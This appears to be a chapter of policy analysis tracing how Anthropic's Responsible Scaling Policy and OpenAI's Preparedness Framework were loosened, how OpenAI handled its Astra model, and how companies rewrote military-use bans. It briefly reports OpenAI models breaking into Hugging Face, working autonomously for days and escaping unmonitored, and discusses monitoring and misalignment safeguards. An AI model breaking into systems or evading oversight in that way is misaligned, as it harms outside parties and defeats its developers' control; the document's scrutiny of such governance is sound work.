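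The next three versions state the promise more directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, opens with a pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Version 2.2* (2025) open with the same sentence. Until 2026, then, Anthropic loosened the promise only by changing what would trigger it and what would satisfy it.

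Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and did a good deal of both. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Anthropic had promised full tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model, and this became six months.
- It had promised a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. It replaced this with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect a model's abilities.
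- The ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help had automatically triggered stricter safeguards. It now triggered only more tests and faster preparation.
- Staff no longer had to use tests specified in advance. They had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

The same version added written reports on capabilities and safeguards, a role for outside experts, and a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

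Anthropic had already failed to keep some of the rules it loosened. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also changed some tests without updating the policy and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance, but also "more flexibility".

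Readers disagreed about how much version 2.0 had weakened the policy. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter objected that the decision was now up to a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only accept or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold.

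Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split the AI-research threshold in two. The changelog also records that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise required it to have ASL-4 tests ready before it had an ASL-3 model. The company said that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its policy page, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced.

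Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of people the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

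Anthropic justified this change by arguing that the ASL-3 weapons threat involved large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to get that through a widely shared jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers in October 2024, and it made this further cut only when the standard was about to apply. Without the cut, the company might have had to strengthen its defences against insiders, delay the model or break its own rule. No public evidence shows whether it could have met the old standard in time.

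### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The recommendations for the industry are demanding, and the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

How much the two sets differ depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard as well. For models that could help expert teams make new and far worse weapons, it recommends security that would probably match the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, but itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For models that could automate AI research, it promises ambitious security projects, close monitoring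 of its own development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", though Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. It completed at least one goal early, which was to build an automated method of finding jailbreaks that could match everything found by the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, nearly three months ahead of the target.

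Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the report too.

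A report must go to outside review only if it both covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could dramatically speed up AI research.

An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay, though the promise depends on the state of the race between AI developers. PC Gamer was therefore not quite right to report that Anthropic had dropped every explicit reference to pausing.

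| State of the race | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Rivals are close, and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
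| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No delay |

One careless rival close behind is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any promise to delay. Rivals are usually that close. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

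This is a competitor clause, but unlike the matching clauses that can lower two companies' safeguards together, it doesn't direct Anthropic to copy a weaker rival. Under a separate provision, Anthropic should make "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it need not delay a model to do so.

### Four more revisions

Anthropic then revised the policy four times in just over three months. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that some changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it.

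| Version | Looser | Tighter or added |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover |
| 3.2 (29 April) | | The Trust can demand an outside review, and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | A model crosses the threshold for new weapons only if it can replace a scarce expert, where significant help used to be enough | The same threshold now covers weapons as bad as COVID-19, where it used to cover only far worse ones |
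| 3.4 (8 July) | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, where all staff with regular clearance used to get them | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction in a public report |

Two of these revisions also changed the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold matters more than the others because it determines when a model counts as "highly capable" and so when the appendix and compulsory outside review apply. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has the company compare progress with what it would have expected without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 kept that comparison and added a second, with the fastest sustained progress ever seen without such help. Under either version, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's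 researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

The second comparison can change whether the threshold is crossed. In a hypothetical case, AI progress once ran at 10 units a year without AI's help and would now have slowed to 5, but AI's help has raised it to 11. Under version 3.1, this could cross the threshold because 11 is more than double the expected 5. Under version 3.4, it does not, because progress would also have to reach 20, double the earlier rate. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect AI improving itself ever faster, and progress might just stay at 11.

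This looks more like a partial return to version 3.0, since the original threshold also used a historical rate, although it looks like a loosening when compared only with version 3.1.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which saw the unredacted report, used the company's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

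In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that crossed a threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. Crossing this threshold under version 3.4 leads instead to security research, monitoring and reports. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page later than the August report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November.

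### The case for the rewrite

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the old policy partly succeeded. It reports that the pause commitment pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous requests, and that ASL-3 turned out to be affordable. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

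It then gives three reasons why the promise would not work at higher levels. The thresholds were hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

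The second reason was that governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. It had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade them to require safeguards from all AI developers, but federal action in the United States had barely begun. The third reason was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at later safety levels. RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

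The central argument, as GovAI also notes, is about collective action. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

A pause by one company reduces overall risk only if keeping its models off the market removes more risk than its loss of influence on everyone else adds. Anthropic estimated neither effect in the announcement. It also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise without having faced that situation.

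Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Anthropic also rejected the less honest option of keeping the promise in name while defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

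### The case against it

Karnofsky also conceded what matters most to critics, that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Some commenters said Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding in this way. Critics such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the rewrite as a reason to trust the company's other promises less.

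Anthropic followed its own rules, which allowed revision, but that doesn't answer this complaint, because other people had made decisions based on the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If the pause commitment was one of those practices, some of them accepted a job partly because of a promise Anthropic later withdrew.

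The timing strengthens the complaint, because Anthropic withdrew the promise as its models approached a threshold and keeping it was about to become burdensome. On 10 February 2026, it said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the first of its AI-research thresholds, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0. It may be sensible to rewrite an unworkable rule before it applies, but a company trying to escape a burdensome promise would have acted at the same time.

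Anthropic gave readers little help in comparing the versions. The changelog entry for the biggest revision is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement, but they still have to find some of the material changes themselves. Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison for version 2.2, which changed one footnote.

### A pause without a promise

Anthropic slowed down anyway in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training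 each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

Supporters of the rewrite can take this as evidence that a company can pause without having promised to. But it also undermines the strongest version of their argument, that a careful developer gains nothing by stopping alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June the company had said a unilateral pause would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. By November it was accepting a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race.

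The two positions are consistent if a company can tolerate a short delay but not an open-ended one. The original promise was to pause until the safeguards were ready, with no time limit, and for the higher levels that could have taken years.

But Anthropic now decides how long each delay lasts, and the 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

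### Did the earlier steps lead to the rewrite?

The best candidate for a slippery slope starts with version 2.1, in which Anthropic dropped its duty to define ASL-4 tests by the time it developed ASL-3 models. It had developed such models by May 2025, so if it had kept the duty, it would have been withdrawing from a published standard nine months later. Instead it could say that its higher levels were "largely undefined". Abandoning a vague obligation probably harms a company's reputation less than abandoning a specific one, so this may have been a cost-lowering slope.

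There are two reasons for doubt. The duty covered tests, so Anthropic could have kept it and still left the ASL-4 safeguards vague. A full definition might also have hastened the rewrite by showing earlier that the company couldn't meet the standard alone. The announcement and the part of Karnofsky's post that deals with revision both rely on the fact that Anthropic could change the policy from the start, rather than on version 2.1. This is also evidence against an attitude-altering slope.

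The reaction doesn't suggest that earlier cuts had reduced the backlash to this one. Even PC Gamer, which mostly covers video games, ran a headline about Anthropic ditching its "defining safety promise". Small-change tolerance doesn't explain version 3.0 either, since the company itself called it a "comprehensive rewrite". There is also little sign of momentum, because critics kept objecting. After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause. Small-change tolerance is more plausible for the later revisions, which the company described as minor or mostly clarifications, but those also gave the Trust new powers.

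Normalisation of deviance fits version 2.0 better than version 3.0. In 2024 Anthropic missed a deadline and a buffer, judged the risk minimal, and then relaxed both rules. The new deadline allowed three extra months, far more than a three-day delay required, though the company also said that frequent testing left too little time for better tests. For version 3.0, in 2026, it argued that rivals would carry on and that governments had not acted, rather than that earlier lapses had been harmless.

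Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a judgement about whether a model was far enough from a threshold, and Anthropic later gave ambiguous thresholds as a reason for rewriting the policy. The vague rule still led to stronger safeguards, because the company took precautions when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a biological threshold. But the ambiguity made it harder to use a crossed threshold to persuade governments, as Anthropic had hoped to do. Fixed tests might not have helped, since a model can pass a test of knowledge without being much use to someone making a weapon.

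The formal power to change the policy did not shift, since version 3.0 kept the old procedure for approving changes. Under version 2.0, staff no longer needed the board to approve tests in advance, but the board kept its say over the policy itself. Showing a power slope would require evidence that an earlier revision had caused people who would have opposed the rewrite to leave or lose influence, and no such evidence is public.

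Anthropic's refusal to adopt a loose definition of ASL-4 resembles one part of an unstable middle. The company preferred an openly non-binding goal to a weak binding rule, much like the voters who want a strict rule but would rather have none than a weak one. But Anthropic never adopted the weak rule, so that compromise could not have led to anything.

The competitor clause can't have led to the rewrite by letting Anthropic match a rival's weaker safeguards, because Anthropic named no such rival. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop commitments if others didn't make them, and this warning may have made it easier to justify abandoning the promise to pause. But the warning was in the original policy, so the 2024 and 2025 revisions didn't introduce it.

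Even without those revisions to its 2023 policy, Anthropic would probably have given up the unilateral promise by February 2026, perhaps sooner. It would have faced the same rivals, the same inaction in Washington and the same safeguards that it could not build alone, as well as a testing schedule that it had already failed to keep. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework already allowed other measures in place of a pause, which suggests that a company can end up with a weak promise without first weakening a stronger one in stages.

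Anthropic tended to change a rule when following it was becoming burdensome. It extended the testing interval after missing it, narrowed the security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and withdrew the pause commitment as its models approached a research threshold. Each change could have happened without the one before. Internal records might show otherwise, for instance if staff planning the rewrite had relied on the missing ASL-4 tests, but the public record fits mounting pressure better than a slippery slope.

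## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to pause. OpenAI still had a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest danger level. It stopped part of its work on Astra for several weeks. Because OpenAI had loosened the framework in April 2025, the episode also tested how much a loosened commitment would still constrain the company.

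### The 2023 framework and its replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. OpenAI was to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, first without safeguards and then with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

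A Preparedness team was to run the tests, forecast risks and send a monthly report to company leaders and the board. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, would assess the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a deputy would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. It published the new version (OpenAI, 2025) on 15 April.

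| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked dangers | Outside the framework |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors "will" check test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary, "when available and feasible" |
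| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority than continuous testing of safeguards |
| Critical cyber ability | Exploiting unknown flaws in all software | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems |
| Developing a Critical model | Only with safeguards that bring the risk down to high | Halted until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which must also minimise the risk during development |

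In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was improving its models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It also expected safety to depend more on safeguards as models became more capable, so it added a written report on the safeguards for dangerous models.

Some changes made the framework stricter or more accurate. OpenAI had planned to judge safeguards by repeating its tests of a model's abilities with the safeguards in place. It now called that method flawed and promised to examine each safeguard more closely. It also made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do, while the new one required this only for many well-protected critical systems. Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning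 and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI didn't list the change to the threshold among its key changes, although it later applied the new definition to Astra.

### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI took persuasion seriously enough to make it the framework's first worked example. A model would be rated High if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

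Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it was already addressing its part through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

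Critics replied that a society-wide response could do little about a model that met the old Critical definition. The rules OpenAI listed govern how its models behave and how people use them, but unlike the old framework, they don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

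### The competitor clause

Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework is a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
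- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI argues that a careless release by another developer raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to the removal of persuasion from the framework.

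The third condition makes the clause safer than one that allows exact matching. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 100 and a rival's 80. OpenAI could go down to 81. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't cite OpenAI as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, because it would have to stay above 81. The two could push each other lower only by misjudging each other's safeguards.

Under a less noticeable passage that may matter more, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without formally invoking the clause or telling anyone.

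### Derived models and outside checks

A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further), distilling it (training another model to imitate it) or compressing it. If the original was below the High threshold, the new model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

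This is sensible for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original. But fine-tuning can add abilities, and OpenAI may not notice an unexpected gain in a model it hasn't tested. The 2023 version called for tests as often as necessary to catch any "non-trivial" change, a lower bar than a significant change. Several small gains in a row could also take a model past the High threshold unnoticed, unless OpenAI compares each new model with the last one it fully tested.

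The 2025 version weakened the promise of outside evaluation, but by less than the change in wording suggests. The earlier version said "will be audited", while the 2025 version provides for outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available. The earlier version already let the Safety Advisory Group decide how often audits took place, and its worked examples assumed that OpenAI could find qualified auditors. The 2025 version also added outside testing of safeguards, on similar conditions.

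OpenAI weakened the wording on audits without mentioning it in the change log or the announcement. It also dropped the monthly report to the board and the promise to consult the board on who sits on the Safety Advisory Group. In the change log, OpenAI describes the changes to governance only as a clarification.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

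For a model with this rating, the framework requires tighter security and protection against misuse. If OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out the misalignment safeguards. If true, this would also have broken the law, because California had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

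OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

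The disputed phrase appears in the framework's column on the risks of a High model, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of the case, Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

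Two other passages bear on the dispute. The passage on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in a tracked area, though its heading describes this only as a "potential response". An appendix lists a lack of autonomy as one of several arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe enough. This suggests that OpenAI could have cited the model's lack of autonomy as evidence that it had met the requirement, but not as a reason the requirement didn't apply. The critics' reading fits the text better, though the dispute may matter less in practice, since the Safety Advisory Group did consider the model's autonomy.

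California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed, although the state later sued OpenAI over a different incident. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a company releases a model.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to meet the rule's autonomy condition even as OpenAI interpreted it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's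 abilities. OpenAI may not have broken the rule, which covers large-scale internal use and may not cover an evaluation.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz called the 2023 version "very vague" and said that it relied on people honouring its spirit. But one convenient interpretation does not amount to a vagueness slope, and OpenAI has not publicly cited GPT-5.3-Codex as a precedent for a later, more dangerous model. OpenAI became stricter after the Hugging Face break-in, extending its monitoring to more training and testing.

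There is better evidence of a cost-lowering slope, because OpenAI's defence in 2026 relied on wording it had added to the framework in 2025. The 2023 version tracked autonomy as a separate danger. The 2025 revision moved long-range autonomy into a lower category for further research, and Mowshowitz strongly objected at the time in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. However, the revision created both the loophole and the rule OpenAI was trying to get around. It introduced the safeguards that OpenAI was accused of leaving out, whereas the 2023 version specifically required evidence of a model's alignment only at the Critical level.

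### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, overlapped with its discovery of what Astra could do. Some reports treated the two as one pause, but OpenAI described them separately in three posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

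| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and that many other tasks remained paused |
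| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical, and its safeguards sufficient for release |

The large run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted it while still holding back some smaller experiments. The company planned to release Astra soon but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

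### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest.

In OpenAI's favour, it found on 7 August only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. For a model that may be heading for that threshold, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, but no halt. By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient. Even if the requirement to halt did apply from 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls that day and stopped the Astra work that didn't meet them. A complete halt could also have stopped the tests that showed how dangerous Astra was. The framework's 2023 version made an exception for work that improves safety, and in August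 OpenAI gave such work priority when it moved tasks into its more secure systems.

The words "halt further development" contain no exception for work under stricter controls, which counts against OpenAI. The company was also less cautious than in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that rating out. By the same logic, it should have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August.

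It is also unclear when OpenAI set the standard for Critical safeguards that Astra had to meet. The framework's appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't. On 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" security requirements over the previous weeks. On 1 September it set out what safeguards for a Critical cyber model must achieve, and in the same post it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

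Some experts thought the halt should have come even earlier. Nolan (2026) reported that Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all thought the models in the July break-in appeared to be Critical. Johnston conceded that the framework was vague about how severe the exploited flaws must be. But that vagueness affects only one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical. The other, carrying out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal, doesn't mention severity. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition. It later wrote that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, but it gave no rating for the other, which was unreleased.

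Much of the disagreement is about the word "specified". A company can specify a standard quickly, in an internal document, long before it has put every safeguard in place. The halting rule therefore probably permitted what OpenAI did, provided that it had a complete standard by 7 August, which outsiders can't check. The 2023 version was stricter, because it required sufficient safeguards to be in place by the time a model became Critical. Separate passages of the 2025 version still require safeguards during development. OpenAI's compliance with those is more doubtful, since on 7 August it was still introducing the controls for a model that already had the abilities.

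### What the pause cost

Whichever reading is right, the slowdown was expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitored. (The Next Web overstated this as "a fifth of the machine"; the estimate doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing.) Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

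The framework caused only part of this. OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the break-in, and the embarrassment would probably have led it to tighten security even without a framework. But it announced the 7 August pause as a response to the possible Critical rating, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which went beyond the new rules for its other models. The framework therefore still constrained the company in 2026, even though OpenAI had loosened it in 2025.

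One reason is that the loosening had mostly affected other parts of the document. The removal of persuasion and the footnote on derived models were irrelevant to a new model with dangerous cyber abilities, and the revised cyber threshold made a Critical rating easier to reach. The competitor clause could have mattered, but OpenAI didn't cite it in any of the three posts.

OpenAI had a halting rule in force when it slowed down, whereas Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause when it delayed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had also just suffered a serious security failure, while Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay. With so many differences between the two cases, comparing them can't show how much a written promise adds.

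### A disputed team and an unfinished rewrite

Another change at OpenAI may have affected who could object the next time the company loosened its safety commitments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, responsibility for the different dangers was divided among senior staff, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still existed.

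Several senior safety staff had also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named, among others, Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams.

If the team did disappear, its loss could be the start of a political-power slope. Under the 2023 framework, the team was responsible for forecasting dangers and could call for an urgent review. The 2025 version doesn't mention the team by name, and the team had no vote on releases in either version. No public evidence links the reorganisation or the departures to an earlier loosening. About a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI still concluded that Astra might be Critical and slowed its work.

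OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It said it was working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. It published an overview of its methods, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but had apparently not released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

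If OpenAI's new wording of the halting rule replaces "halt further development" with a duty to pause only the work that falls short of its security controls, the company will have rewritten the standard to match what it did in August, a sign of normalisation of deviance. The change could still be justified, but OpenAI would need to show that continuing some of the work on Astra was as safe as stopping all of it. The absence of harm would not be enough to show that.

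## Company bans on military use

The argument over Astra was about whether a model had crossed a threshold, but a flat ban on military use has none, so a company that wants to sell to an army usually has to rewrite the ban. OpenAI, Meta and Google all rewrote theirs between January 2024 and February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on military use, and the US government tried to cut it off from federal work.

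### Three bans rewritten

| Company | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Banned uses include "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm oneself or others, with weapons development as an example |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or espionage | The same ban, with an exception for US defence agencies, their contractors and similar bodies in four allied countries |
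| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights |

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use on 10 January 2024 as part of a wider rewrite of its usage policy. Palazzolo reports in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that hardly anyone noticed until The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) two days later. A spokesperson quoted by The Decoder said OpenAI wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", but would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out all military use.

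OpenAI's more specific reason was that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it wasn't clear that the old policy allowed this. According to Army Technology, the company wanted "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

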